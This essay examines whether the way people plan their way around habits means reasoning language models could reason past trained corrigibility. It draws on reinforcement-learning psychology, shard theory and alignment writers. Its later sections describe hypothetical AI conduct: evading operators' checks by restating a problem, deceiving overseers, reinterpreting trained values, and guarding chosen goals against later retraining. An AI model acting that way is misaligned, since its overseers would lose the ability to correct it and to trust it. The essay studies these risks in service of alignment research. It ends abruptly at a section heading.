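# Human planning over habit as a guide to reasoning in AI systems

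## The argument from human planning, and the ideas it uses

A driver who takes the same road to work every morning hardly decides to take it. When roadworks close that road, the driver can plan a new route by thinking about where the other streets lead, though some drivers will head for the closed road anyway. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, use this case to introduce the distinction between acting from habit and acting from a plan, which psychologists have studied for a century.

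Some writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as their developers intend, apply the same distinction to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Training gives such a model many heuristics, which are learned tendencies to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation without working out the consequences. Developers try to make accepting correction from people one of these tendencies. According to the argument from human planning, this may not be enough. People also act mostly on learned tendencies, yet they can reason their way to actions that none of those tendencies would produce, including ways around rules. A model that reasons might do the same. How good the comparison is depends on what habits and plans consist of in people, and on how far a language model has either.

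### Habit and goal-directed action

On an ordinary morning, the driver could be planning or acting from habit, since a careful planner would also choose the usual road. Experimenters therefore change what the action is worth and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of this work in animals and people, Dolan and Dayan (2013) give two criteria for goal-directed action. The action has to reflect knowledge of what it leads to, and the person or animal has to want that result at the moment of choosing. A habit is a response that past reward has reinforced, and it persists for a while whatever the result is now worth.

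The standard test is outcome devaluation. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then makes the food unappealing away from the lever, for instance by pairing it with illness. The rat then goes back to the lever, which now delivers nothing. If food still came out, the rat could learn afresh from the bad experience, and the test would no longer show what the rat was acting on when it pressed. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) reports that the psychologist Adams found that moderately trained rats left the lever alone, while extensively trained rats kept pressing it even though the food had made them ill.

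Experiments with people follow the same logic. In one by Valentin and colleagues, which Dolan and Dayan review, volunteers received a moderate amount of training on two actions that produced different foods, then ate one of the foods until they wanted no more of it. Afterward they chose the action for that food less often, so they were still acting for the result. Tricomi and colleagues found that people with little training adjusted when the food lost its value, while people with a great deal of training did not, as with the rats. An action can thus begin as goal-directed and become a habit through repetition alone, with no visible change in the action.

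### Stored values and predicted outcomes

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how systems learn from reward, defines the distinction between planning and habit more exactly. Its basic quantity is the value of an action *a* in a situation *s*, written Q(s, a), which is the total reward to expect after taking that action. A system can calculate this value in two ways.

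A model-based chooser works it out when the choice comes up, from a model of the world. The model has two parts, a transition function T, which gives the probability that an action leads to each possible next situation s′, and a reward function R, which gives the worth of getting there. In Morris and Cushman's presentation, the value is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [ R(s, a, s′) + max Q(s′, a′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next situations and the last term is the value of the best action available from each of them. Since that term needs the same calculation again, the chooser is searching a tree of possible futures. This is planning in the sense that matters here: choosing actions by predicting where they lead and comparing the outcomes.

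A model-free chooser has neither T nor R. It keeps a cached value for each action, a stored estimate that it consults without recomputing, and corrects the estimate a little after each experience:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received and α is the learning rate, which sets how much one experience changes the estimate. Morris and Cushman use the driver to explain the difference. A driver who plans knows that turning left here leads to Cedar Street and that Cedar Street is the fastest way to work. A model-free driver has only learned that turning left here is good.

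Habits can outlast their usefulness because cached values change gradually with experience. Suppose the cached value of turning left is 10 and the learning rate is 0.1. On the first morning of the roadworks, turning left earns no reward, so its value falls only to 9, which may still be higher than the value of any other turn. A planner who hears about the closure on the radio changes one entry in the transition function, and the value of turning left drops sharply before the trip begins.

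Gershman and colleagues describe cached values as inflexible but easy to use, and planning as flexible but computationally demanding, because the tree of possible futures grows quickly. One proposal is that planning governs behaviour early on, while the cached values are still poor, and habit takes over as they become accurate. People's choices shift towards the model-free pattern when they have to hold something else in memory. Gershman and colleagues also cite research on virtual mazes in which, after nine trips along one route, most participants overlooked half of the shortcuts that later opened up. Habit can still be rational, because in a stable world it leads to much the same choices as planning for far less effort. It fails mainly when the world changes in a way the person knows about but has not yet experienced.

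An experiment called the two-step task can distinguish the two methods in a single person. The participant chooses left or right on a first screen, which leads to a green or a yellow second screen, where another choice may win a reward. Left leads to green four times in five and to yellow otherwise; right does the reverse. Suppose someone goes left, lands on yellow, and wins. A planner will go right next time, because right usually leads to yellow. A model-free chooser will go left again, because left came before the win. Morris and Cushman report that people consistently do some of each.

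### Whether there are two systems

Outside the laboratory, the best-known version of the distinction is dual-process theory, popularized by Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a handbook for engineers, gives the usual summary, in which System 1 is fast, automatic and intuitive, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful, and handles planning and unfamiliar problems. Alignment writers often use the terms from all these accounts interchangeably. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (Seth Herd, 2025) uses "system 1", "habitual", "automatic" and "model-free" for one type of cognition, and "system 2", "controlled", "goal-directed" and "model-based" for the other.

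The main criticism of this picture is that the names don't all describe the same two systems. Speed, effort, sensitivity to outcomes and use of a world model are different properties, and one can be present without the others. A clerk working slowly through a checklist is deliberating, in the sense of thinking explicitly and step by step before acting, but isn't comparing outcomes. Dolan and Dayan, whose field depends on the dichotomy, say that researchers have realized it in "many, slightly different, and only partly compatible, ways", and that its two ends probably lie on a spectrum. The formulas also blur the distinction, because the model-free rule above looks ahead slightly when it uses the value of the next situation. Some psychologists also dispute whether model-free learning is the right account of habit.

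Dezfouli and Balleine objected more specifically that people have no model-free values at all. They argued that apparent habits are chains of actions which a planner selects as a unit, as when someone decides to tie their shoes and then goes through the movements automatically. Morris and Cushman tested this by changing the rewards in the two-step task from win-or-nothing to a scale from −5 to 5, so that chained actions could no longer imitate model-free choice. Participants showed signs of both mechanisms, so "habit" covers at least two things, model-free choice and chains of actions that a planner selects.

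Brain studies also support the division between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. Dolan and Dayan describe studies in which damage to one part of a rat's striatum, a structure deep in the brain, keeps behaviour goal-directed even after long training, while damage to a neighbouring part makes habits appear early. The circuits are partly distinct, although in a healthy animal they probably work at the same time and compete. The argument from human planning is compatible with this overlap, because it requires only that people sometimes choose an act for its predicted result when their stored tendencies favour another. The two-step task and the devaluation experiments both support that much.

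### How a language model gets heuristics, and how it reasons

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Developers first train it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast body of text, adjusting the weights slightly after each error to improve its predictions. They then train it further on its own outputs, making the responses they reward more likely. Within this later stage, Herd distinguishes training for good character (usually described as "helpful, harmless, and honest"), training to carry out whatever task the user sets, and training to solve hard problems by reasoning.

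Nobody writes a rule into the weights at any point. What training leaves behind, on the view at issue here, is a mass of heuristics. Thane Ruthenis, in *Value Formation*, defines a heuristic as a function that looks at some inferred part of the world and recommends certain actions. Such a thing can look purposeful without containing a purpose. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives the example of a program that has learned the video game Pong. It may have no model of what happens when the paddle moves, and may simply repeat whatever won before. As long as the game stays the same, it behaves much as if it were aiming to win. The entry's term for this is "pseudoconsequentialist", in contrast with consequentialist reasoning, which picks actions because of their predicted results. (The moral theory of the same name is a separate matter.)

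A language model can reason through the text it writes. It produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the whole. Before an answer or an action, it can write out a chain of thought in which it lists options, predicts what each would lead to, and picks one. Each token comes from a pass through fixed weights, which looks more like a trained response than like planning. But the text carries intermediate results forward, so a long chain can reach a conclusion that no single pass would have produced. This is why people apply the labels from psychology to models inconsistently. Roitman counts language models as System 2 machines outright, because they work token by token and can reason at length. Herd draws the line within a model's activity, at the point where it stops simply following its goals and begins to reason about them. Herd imagines an agent sorting product reviews. It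 finishes a subtask, reasons about what the subtask was for, returns to the user's request, and may then reason about what that request was for.

### Corrigibility, and why some think it unnatural

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let people correct, retrain or shut it down. In the strict sense, which Steven Byrnes describes in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), the system does not try to stop its developers from switching it off or changing its goals. It leaves its off-switch working and repairs the switch if it breaks, but it does not press the switch itself or talk people into pressing it. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, describes corrigible goals as ones that "allow changes requested through designated channels". It explains that corrigibility matters during training because a system that has only partly learned its intended goal often has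 an incentive to avoid having that goal updated further.

The anti-naturality claim generalizes from that incentive to the view that corrigibility conflicts with how any system pursues outcomes effectively. Almost any outcome is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, keeps its present goal and has some control over its surroundings, so these become instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help to achieve something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add a second argument in *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that solving hard problems means finding strategies nobody anticipated and getting around obstacles. A restriction imposed by the developers is one more obstacle to the task, so the thinking that gets past other obstacles will tend to get past it too.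 On this view, a developer cannot keep the problem-solving and remove the evasion, because they are the same skill. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the same site, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a smart AI able to prevent its developer from changing its goals would not, by default, allow the change.

One reply is that this reasoning applies to systems that pursue outcomes, and that a bundle of heuristics pursues none. For example, a model with a trained tendency to cooperate when its developers want to retrain it would simply cooperate. It is not steering towards some further result that retraining would put at risk, so it has no incentive to resist. Byrnes offers a milder version, in which a system can care both about future states of the world and about other things, such as people staying in control along the way. Byrnes takes humans as proof that a system with such a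 mixture is possible and can still be very capable. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* likewise rests much of its hope for safety on "virtuous" or "deontological" dispositions, which rule out certain conduct directly, whether or not the AI shares people's long-term aims.

The reply matters because it fits what developers do. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026), an uneasy commentary on the document that Anthropic uses to shape the character of its Claude models, observes that developers now align models by describing the personality they want, including deference, in ordinary language, and that a formal solution to corrigibility is not in sight. If this produces a learned disposition with nothing underneath that pursues outcomes, the anti-naturality claim seems not to apply. The argument from human planning is meant to show that the claim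 still applies.

### The argument in five steps

1. *People's impulses are learned heuristics.* Someone standing in a queue reaches for a phone because doing so has been pleasant before, and a great deal of daily conduct is like this. The argument needs human action to start from stored tendencies of broadly the same kind as a model's, or nothing about people would carry over. It can allow that some impulses are innate. It is harder to say how many it can allow, because the innate ones may be what holds people steady when they reason.

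2. *People still reason to means that no habit contains.* Arbital's illustration is a chess move that wins a game, which wins a tournament, which wins the money to rent a car to drive to the shop for milk. No past reward has stamped in that sequence. The pieces may well be habitual, just as the driver on the new route still brakes and steers without thinking. What has to be new is the combination, and the person has to choose it because of where it leads. An old routine recalled in a new place would not count.

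3. *Some of those means evade rules and institutions.* An employee who needs a manager's signature for any purchase above a certain sum may split one order into two. For the comparison to work, it is not enough that some people break rules, since a person who never cared about a rule resembles a model that never learned to accept correction. The argument needs people who have acquired the habit of compliance, who feel its pull, and who nonetheless work out a way round and take it.

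4. *Language models also reason on top of heuristics.* This needs the written reasoning to affect what the model does, and at least part of that reasoning to consist in predicting results and comparing them. A chain of thought that merely decorated a response already settled in the weights would not do, and neither would one that copied the look of human planning without its function. Writing in 2023, Ruthenis granted in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* that the language models of the time had no plotting planner inside them, and took this as a sign that they were not yet general intelligences, rather than as a refutation of the older arguments. Whether the fourth step holds therefore depends on which models one has in mind, and in particular on how much training in reasoning they have had.

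5. *So a corrigible heuristic does not guarantee corrigible conduct.* For this to follow, the heuristic must be able to govern a model's immediate responses without governing every plan the model can reach. Soares, in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), gives one way this could happen: a trained aversion may fail to attach to a plan that the system represents in more abstract terms. Herd gives another. A model that examines its own goals might go on understanding niceness perfectly well and conclude that niceness was never its main goal. People who reflect on their values mostly keep them, but Herd credits this to brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward, and says that language models have no counterpart. The step also needs planning to be able to escape the tendencies that gave rise to it, which shard theory, the view that learned values themselves push for or against plans, gives some reason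 to doubt. The conclusion denies only a guarantee, and for that a single feasible line of reasoning from a corrigible disposition to incorrigible conduct is enough. Someone could accept all five steps and still expect models to follow such a line very rarely. To conclude that a trained disposition will probably fail, one would need to know how often reasoning overrides disposition, in people and in models.

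## The view that planning overrides learned habits

Thane Ruthenis reaches this view by starting from shard theory, which the view's main opponents hold. In shard theory, a person's brain learns a model of the world along with many heuristics attached to it, which persist because acting on them once led to reward. For example, a child may learn to grab any lollipop they see. As the child's model of the world grows, the same heuristic can respond to a lollipop in the next room, and eventually to the thought of a job that would pay for many lollipops. The active heuristics compete by pushing for or against the options the person is considering, and the outcome determines what the person does.

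Ruthenis accepts much of this but thinks it predicts that people change slowly. A value held since childhood has had decades of reinforcement, so it should nearly always prevail over a newer one. Yet an argument sometimes changes people's conduct at once. Ruthenis describes someone who donates to the local community, eats pork and is strongly averse to killing. Utilitarian philosophy may persuade this person to stop favouring local causes, although any utilitarian heuristic would be far too new to outweigh the older ones. A convincing proof that pigs are sentient may persuade them to stop eating pork. The pork example is weaker evidence, since the old aversion to killing could explain why the person stopped once their beliefs about pigs had changed. The turn to utilitarianism is harder to explain by an old heuristic, though a shard theorist might point to a long-standing wish to be consistent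 or good.

Ruthenis also imagines a person trapped in a totalitarian state that monitors its citizens for the wrong beliefs. Someone who valued their life above all else would work out which values the authorities wanted to see and display only those, overriding their natural responses. Hardly anyone has a heuristic for this, yet people who have never lived under such a regime can say roughly what they would do, and they could adapt the performance to whatever the regime demanded. The example requires only that people can form this plan and act on it for a while, regardless of how well real people have kept up such pretences. Ruthenis infers that people have a planner, a process of deliberation that can devise a new way of behaving and put it into effect by working around ingrained values, without first changing them.

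Ruthenis concedes that none of these cases refutes shard theory outright, and that a strong enough value can disrupt a plan. In the surveillance state, for example, love for a child or a deep trauma might make the citizen's pretense fail. At other times the person acts on habit without planning at all. In Ruthenis's account, the planner has no aims of its own. It looks for plans that satisfy the person's learned values taken together, each weighted by its strength. The citizen feigns belief because one of those values, staying alive, outweighs the rest. The planner can therefore set aside any particular heuristic when it finds a course of action that suits the others better, which is a narrower claim than the word "override" suggests.

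The planner has to interpret each learned heuristic, and often more than one reading is possible. Someone who panics at the sight of a spider can treat the panic as an unwanted reflex to get rid of, or as a value ("I dislike spiders"). Someone who grew up with the habits of a moral code can treat its rules as binding in themselves, or conclude that they were a rough method for making people happy and start breaking them whenever another act would make people happier. Both readings fit the person's past behaviour equally well. An AI could likewise treat a trained habit of accepting correction as binding in itself or as a rough method for achieving something else, so Ruthenis's account of how a planner chooses between such readings matters for AI.

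### How a general search could take over

*Value Formation* describes how a mind might develop under any process that makes only small, immediate improvements. Evolution is one such process. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network's weights during training, is another. The account begins with an agent that has a model of the world and a set of heuristics good enough to secure, say, half the reward on offer. Ruthenis then stipulates that the environment is too complex for fixed heuristics to suffice, and that training has just built a general-purpose search into the agent. The search takes a world-model W, some quantity x that W represents, and a target value x*, and returns

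search(W, x, x*) = the available actions that, according to W, bring x closest to x*

The same planning procedure can search for a winning chess move or a quicker route to work, depending on the goal, while a chess heuristic can only produce chess moves.

The account's largest assumption is that this search will arise at all. Ruthenis has argued elsewhere that sufficiently varied training must produce it, because no memory could hold a heuristic for every situation, so a system that does well everywhere must be able to devise new ones. This is plausible but hard to test, because if a system trained on many tasks turned out to have no general search, one could always reply that the tasks weren't varied enough. Ruthenis also separates the theory from claims about particular systems. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* calls it "not at all obvious" that current training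 methods produce the agents the older arguments describe, and says there is little evidence on the matter.

Given a search, something has to supply its targets. One might expect training to aim it straight at reward. Ruthenis argues that this wouldn't happen, because the heuristics contain know-how that the agent has stored nowhere else. An agent that bypassed them would perform worse at first, and a process that makes only immediate improvements never takes a step that makes things worse. The heuristics therefore come to direct the search, and Ruthenis describes three ways in which they can do so, all of which people will recognize:

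- *Through its inputs.* A heuristic can set the problem, or add a condition that every solution has to meet. Someone in pain can think of nothing except how to stop the pain.
- *Through its process.* A heuristic can bias the thinking while it is under way, as when a frightened person's mind shies away from any plan that involves the thing they fear.
- *Through its output.* A heuristic can replace the action that the search recommends. A person staggers back from a sudden threat, whatever they had been planning to do.

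A heuristic of accepting correction could work in any of these ways. It could add to every problem the condition that developers must remain able to intervene, turn the system's reasoning away from plans to evade developers, or, if both failed, stop the system just before it carried out such a plan. If all three kept working, the system's planning would remain corrigible however capable it became.

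Ruthenis expects the heuristics' hold to weaken, partly because the search can study them. At first the search receives only their promptings, much as a person gets a hunch without the reasons behind it. Training could fix this by rewriting every heuristic in a form the search can read. It could also make the search better at inferring what each heuristic does, by recording when the heuristic becomes active and what follows, and by trying it on imagined situations. Ruthenis expects training to favour the second route, because one general improvement is plausibly quicker than a separate change to each heuristic.

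In a discussion below the essay, Ruthenis illustrates the result with a person resting at night in an unfamiliar forest. The person hears crunching sounds and is suddenly on guard, without knowing why. Afterwards they put the reaction into words as a rule to beware of sounds like that at night. They can now teach the rule to a child, or avoid camping beside a noisy waterfall. If they ask what the reaction was for, they may conclude that it kept predators from surprising them, and begin to watch for strange smells and movement in the grass as well. Later they camp in a forest where they are almost certain there are no predators. The crunching still alarms them, but they ignore the alarm because they know what it is for and that it doesn't apply here.

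Ruthenis argues that the search then begins to set its own problems. It can account for the heuristics in advance, and it finds better ways of reaching their aims than the heuristics contain. As the search becomes more useful, training gives it more of the agent's computing capacity, and the heuristics stop controlling it and instead provide it with information. This stage has less support than the earlier ones. Ruthenis gives reasons why an agent would do better with a freer search, but doesn't show that each small reduction in the heuristics' control would immediately help the agent, which a process of small improvements requires. Alex Turner, who helped to develop shard theory, replied that he saw no reason for heuristics to lose control. Even in Ruthenis's account, many heuristics survive, because deliberation is too slow to rely on in situations such as a fight.

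### Merging many aims into one

By this point the search has a long list of aims, one for each heuristic it has covered. Ruthenis expects it to condense the list, for several reasons. An agent whose aims change from moment to moment works against its own past and future actions, and checking a long list at every decision takes time. Aims tied to familiar details are useless in unfamiliar places. A person who has absorbed only the norms of one small society would be lost in an alien civilization, but someone who cares about satisfying preferences in general could still make moral judgements there.

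The agent merges heuristics by looking for a common purpose. Suppose one heuristic keeps a quantity x near some level, another does the same for y, and together they happen to keep a third quantity z within a narrow range. The agent may conclude that both were for controlling z, and adopt that as a new aim, roughly as strong as the two old ones combined. x and y then no longer matter in themselves, so if holding x steady stops helping z, the agent lets x go. Ruthenis gives the example of a person with an instinctive horror of murder who decides that the horror was really about people dying, and then becomes able to kill a serial killer. Another example is a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows. Once he realizes that he values them as signs of status, he would happily exchange them for yachts and champagne, which would have made no sense to him as a child.

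When two aims conflict and the search finds no common purpose, it can add up the strengths of the heuristics that count against each option and choose the option with the smallest total. Suppose one heuristic counts against going without a cigarette with strength 4, and a concern for health counts against smoking with strength 7. The search chooses going without, and if the two always conflict in these proportions, it never chooses smoking. It may also be possible to break the losing aim into the purposes behind it. If smoking was a way to relax and to feel cool, something else might serve both purposes without harming the lungs.

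Ruthenis does not apply this argument to corrigibility step by step, but it extends there easily. Where aims conflict, accepting correction becomes one consideration among others, and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Merging could do more damage. Developers reward a language model for accepting correction, and correction usually improves its work. A search for this habit's purpose might identify it as better work. The system would then accept correction only when that led to better work, and would have no reason to comply if it thought its developers were mistaken. Ruthenis fears the same for concern about human beings: an AI might decide that it had valued humanity as an instance of something more abstract, and trade people away as the vain man trades a car for a yacht. For this reason Ruthenis would not rely on good heuristics at all, and would prefer to catch the system just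 after the search appears, delete its learned values, and connect the search directly to a target such as corrigibility.

Much of this reasoning assumes that a trained system divides into parts that each concern a recognizable thing, such as chess or spiders. Ruthenis lists proving that "heuristic" is a meaningful way to describe such a system as work still to be done. The human examples show that people sometimes reinterpret their values in the way the account requires, but not how often someone who looks for the purpose behind a rule ends up abandoning it. Many people who reflect on why murder is wrong remain just as opposed to it.

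### Heuristics that protect themselves

*Value Formation* also describes a mechanism that would stop the merging, in which some heuristics act on thinking itself. A person may refuse to entertain any line of thought that ends with hating their friends, or may decide to keep certain principles unchanged and accept the resulting inconsistency. According to Ruthenis, "this is how deontologists happen". These heuristics have an advantage over others in shaping the final goal, and Ruthenis thinks AI systems are as likely to have them as people are.

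This leaves open the possibility of training a lasting disposition to accept correction, but the disposition would have to block any reasoning that threatened it before that reasoning reached a conclusion. Ruthenis doubts that developers could arrange this, because it would take control of the system's mind robust enough to align it outright. In the discussion, however, Ruthenis suggested that developers might shift the balance of power among a system's processes so that merging stops early, as it does in human deontologists, and called the idea "promising at first glance".

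On Ruthenis's account, a language model's trained habits may be easier to reason around than a person's. A person's heuristics keep adapting throughout life, so they can come to detect new ideas that threaten them, as a believer learns to recognize the arguments that lead to doubt. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it runs, so its heuristics can respond only to what training prepared them for, however far its written reasoning has gone beyond that.

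Fixed weights also make the results of reasoning less durable. When someone lives by a reinterpreted value for a few years, it becomes a habit, and the habits it came from may fade because nothing rewards them any more. A conclusion that a language model reaches in its chain of thought remains a piece of text. Unless the system stores it, the next conversation begins with the original heuristics.

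### Why blocking particular thoughts may not be enough

Ruthenis's account depends on a search that studies and merges values. Nate Soares reaches a similar conclusion without relying on such a search, by considering what happens when developers train a system to avoid a particular kind of thought. His *Deep Deceptiveness* is a reply to researchers at AI laboratories who had told him that training AI systems not to deceive might be enough.

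Soares describes an AI that uses a laboratory to do research and has been trained to break off any line of thought that leads towards deceiving its operators. When the operators' checks begin to delay its work, the AI can't think about getting past them, because the trained aversion interrupts every attempt. It can still notice an unexplained delay, though, and apply general problem-solving methods that have worked well on harmless tasks, such as looking at a problem from a different angle or restating it in simpler terms. One restatement happens to leave out the features that trigger the aversion, and the AI then finds a way of working that avoids the checks. Something similar can happen when an employee splits a purchase in two to stay under an approval limit. Many people would look for a way to keep the work moving, though few would set out to evade a manager's control.

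Soares's story is meant to show that the usefulness of deception is "a fact about the world rather than the AI". Training can remove particular thoughts about that fact, but a system that is good at exploiting helpful facts can still reach it by many other routes. Developers can't close those routes by the same means. Training a system to avoid open thoughts of deception does little harm to its abilities, because it hardly needs them for its tasks, but training it not to combine useful methods in new ways would cripple it, since that is much of what intelligence consists of. Soares adds that an AI that checks its own reasoning for faults will discover subjects on which its thoughts keep breaking off, and may treat this as a malfunction to repair.

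If this view is right, good behaviour in early systems is weak evidence about later ones. Soares compares this to people who would refuse to stab a hundred civilians in a line but might drop a bomb that kills tens of thousands. Gradient descent changes a system gradually, but its behaviour can still change suddenly. A system can learn a general method in small steps across many harmless tasks, and that method can lead to deception the first time the system applies it to an obstacle its operators created. The argument is also hard to test before this happens, because training would seem to work for some time even if the argument were correct.

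Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real systems to fail in stranger ways. Mark Xu, an alignment researcher who commented on a draft, asked why the nearest route around the trained aversion would be so elaborate when a more mundane one might work, and Soares agreed that the question was fair. A mundane route would probably make the problem more common but easier to catch. Xu also said that most people who want non-deceptive AI hope to train it to report its own reasoning faithfully, rather than only punishing deception. Soares replied that training for honest reports has a similar problem, because a system can understand its own workings without being motivated to report them.

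The story assumes that the AI has objectives which deceiving the operators would serve, and isn't just a bundle of heuristics with no further aim. Soares defends this assumption in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, arguing that an AI can't do well on long tasks unless it robustly pursues some target, adjusting its actions whenever something gets in the way. The target may not be the one its developers intended. Early humans behaved much as though they wanted to pass on as many genes as possible, but the use of birth control later showed that humans were pursuing a looser collection of things that used to have that effect. If Soares is right, the AI that developers want for long and difficult projects will have to pursue outcomes to some extent.

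Soares sees two ways to prevent deception. Developers could build a system that really would not benefit from deceiving them, so that it would correctly decide against deception if it considered it. Or they could make sure that the system's methods never combine to produce deception. Soares thinks this is possible in principle, but only for people who understand how the system's mind works far better than anyone proposing simple training does.

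### Models that reason about their own goals

Seth Herd applies the same idea to the agents that developers will probably build from language models. He assumes that training has gone well, so that the model is honest and considerate and has no hidden purpose. *Seven sources of goals in LLM agents* lists the goals a model reaches by reasoning as a separate source, alongside the goals implicit in the text it learned from and those instilled by later training. Herd suggests that this reasoning combines what all the other sources contribute.

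An obvious objection is that an agent has no motive to question its highest goal, since an agent that wants to fetch the coffee won't get it by deciding to want something else. Herd agrees, but points out that misunderstanding a goal also gets in the way of achieving it. A language model's highest goals are implicit in its weights, and neither the model nor its developers know precisely what they are, so an agent that routinely clarifies its instructions and subgoals has some reason to clarify its highest goals as well. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* adds that an AI would probably use "a lot of the same machinery" to do its work and to discover that its behaviour doesn't suit its goals, so developers can't easily separate the two.

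Reasoning can also take a model well outside the situations it was trained on. A person asked for five dollars may wonder what they would do the next hundred times someone asked. Similarly, a model could wonder how its values would apply if it controlled its own situation, or the world, and training gives little guidance about that. Herd thinks it could conclude that being helpful only ever meant acting on suggestions in the preceding text, that it can supply goals perfectly well without people, or that preventing harm matters most and justifies forcing people to be safe. Herd doesn't claim that any one of these conclusions is likely, but worries that other plausible readings of the model's values may together be more probable than the one the developers intended.

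Further training might prevent this, but Herd gives two reasons for doubt. First, training discourages a model from changing its goal partway through a practice task, because the model then fails the task. But this pressure fades once the changes stop happening in practice, so the inhibition ends up only about as strong as training required, and a stronger push during real use could overcome it. Second, developers could try to train the model never to reason about its highest goals, but it would still need to reason very well about every other subject, including the user's intentions. Herd expects such a barrier to fail eventually, and notes that a single lapse might be enough if the model can remember what it concluded. A model that decided which of its goals mattered most would also have a motive to protect that decision from later change, so a mistaken conclusion could become permanent.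 The same motive could preserve good values if the model settled on those first, which Herd once expected and now considers possible but unlikely by default.

Herd argues well that models have reason to examine their goals, but mostly assumes that their conduct would then change. People can question whether thirst should be among their goals, but they stay thirsty whatever they decide. Herd answers that a language model lacks the human mechanisms for empathy and social reward, so its values are closer to habits of thought. Herd acknowledges that there was little evidence when the essay appeared in 2025, and reports a single trial conversation with Claude Opus 4.1. With a good deal of prompting, the model produced many of the essay's arguments itself and expressed an interest in guarding against shifts in its own values.

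*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) has since provided more systematic evidence on part of the question. Stroganov gave six models released between 2024 and 2025 the tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. In each of 54 runs, a model began with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. In some runs the model was asked to improve itself, in others to make itself happier, and in the rest it was given no goal. All six models wrote honesty, clarity and curiosity into their prompts, and these values remained through repeated rewriting, even in a run where GPT-4o went through more than a hundred versions.

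This counts somewhat against the idea that a model's values drift as soon as it can revise them, but it is a mild test of Herd's worry. Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not how the models then behaved. The weights stayed the same throughout, so the values that training had instilled guided every revision. The models chose what to preserve, but nobody pressed them on what their values were for, which is the question that undermines values in Ruthenis's account. Stroganov also separated values endorsed in a prompt from rules merely stated there, and coded safety as a rule in the Claude models' prompts. Ruthenis would expect a planner to treat the two differently, since it would be more likely to ask what a rule is for.

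The runs were also much shorter than the reasoning some writers have in mind. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Steven Byrnes imagines closing a group of AI systems in a box and opening it only after they have made as much intellectual progress as human civilization has made over centuries (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). To get that far, the systems would have to keep ideas that work and discard those that don't. Byrnes argues that their original training would influence them less and less, until selection by results determined everything they did. He thinks language models are not suited to such progress and never will be. If that is right, their learned values might survive, but the models could not do the open-ended research that many people hope to get from them.

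## The view that learned values control planning

Shard theory starts from the same learned heuristics as Ruthenis's account but gives them a different role in planning. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of essays, sets out the view that a person's values simply are learned heuristics, which steer deliberation as well as immediate responses. On this view, a planner that escaped all of its learned heuristics would have no goals.

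Each of these values is a shard. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was then working, uses friendship as its example. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. After many such moments, the person has a friendship shard, which becomes active in situations involving the friend and favours the kinds of action that went well before.

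Unlike a habit, such as the driver's cached value for turning left, a shard can also respond to a future the person has only predicted, as the child's liking for lollipops did. Turner gives the example of a learned tendency that acts during planning, making candy a subgoal when the person is hungry and a half-formed plan makes candy look obtainable.

### A profitable betrayal

Suppose Ben tells his friend Anna, in confidence, that he is about to make an offer for a shop whose owner is asking far too little. Anna could buy the shop first and resell it. She has never done anything like this, so the idea comes from planning rather than habit, and her wish for money keeps her attention on it.

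To judge the scheme, Anna has to predict what would follow, and she predicts that Ben would find out. Years of friendship have made Ben's distress painful to her, whether she sees, remembers or imagines it. The scheme now looks much worse, so she drops it. She may go on planning with the same information and offer to put up half the money.

Her care for Ben could stop a scheme she had never met before because it is about Ben rather than a list of forbidden acts. A shard theorist could hope for the same from a well-trained AI. If training made a system averse to the idea of its developers losing control, the aversion would count against any plan that the system foresaw leading to that result, including plans it was never trained to avoid. Human planning would then be evidence that trained dispositions survive deliberation, since people can often think of profitable betrayals that they would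 never carry out.

In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Quintin Pope said that values influence both which plans come to mind and how a person ranks them. For example, people who wonder how to get someone's mother out of a burning building think of firefighters, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that options also come to mind first because they are familiar or easy, which has little to do with values. Pope answered that people endorse some of these tendencies more than others, partly because of what other people encourage in them.

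The evidence for shard theory is mixed. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared the theory with research on learning and found that its emphasis on context resembles what psychologists know about conditioning. But the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make values less tied to particular situations. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a neural network that moves through mazes containing a piece of cheese. The network pursued different goals depending on the context, and the researchers could redirect it by changing a single number inside it. So a trained network can have something like shards. But this network only chose moves in a maze, so the study can't show whether such goals persist when a system reasons about them.

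### Whether there is a separate planner

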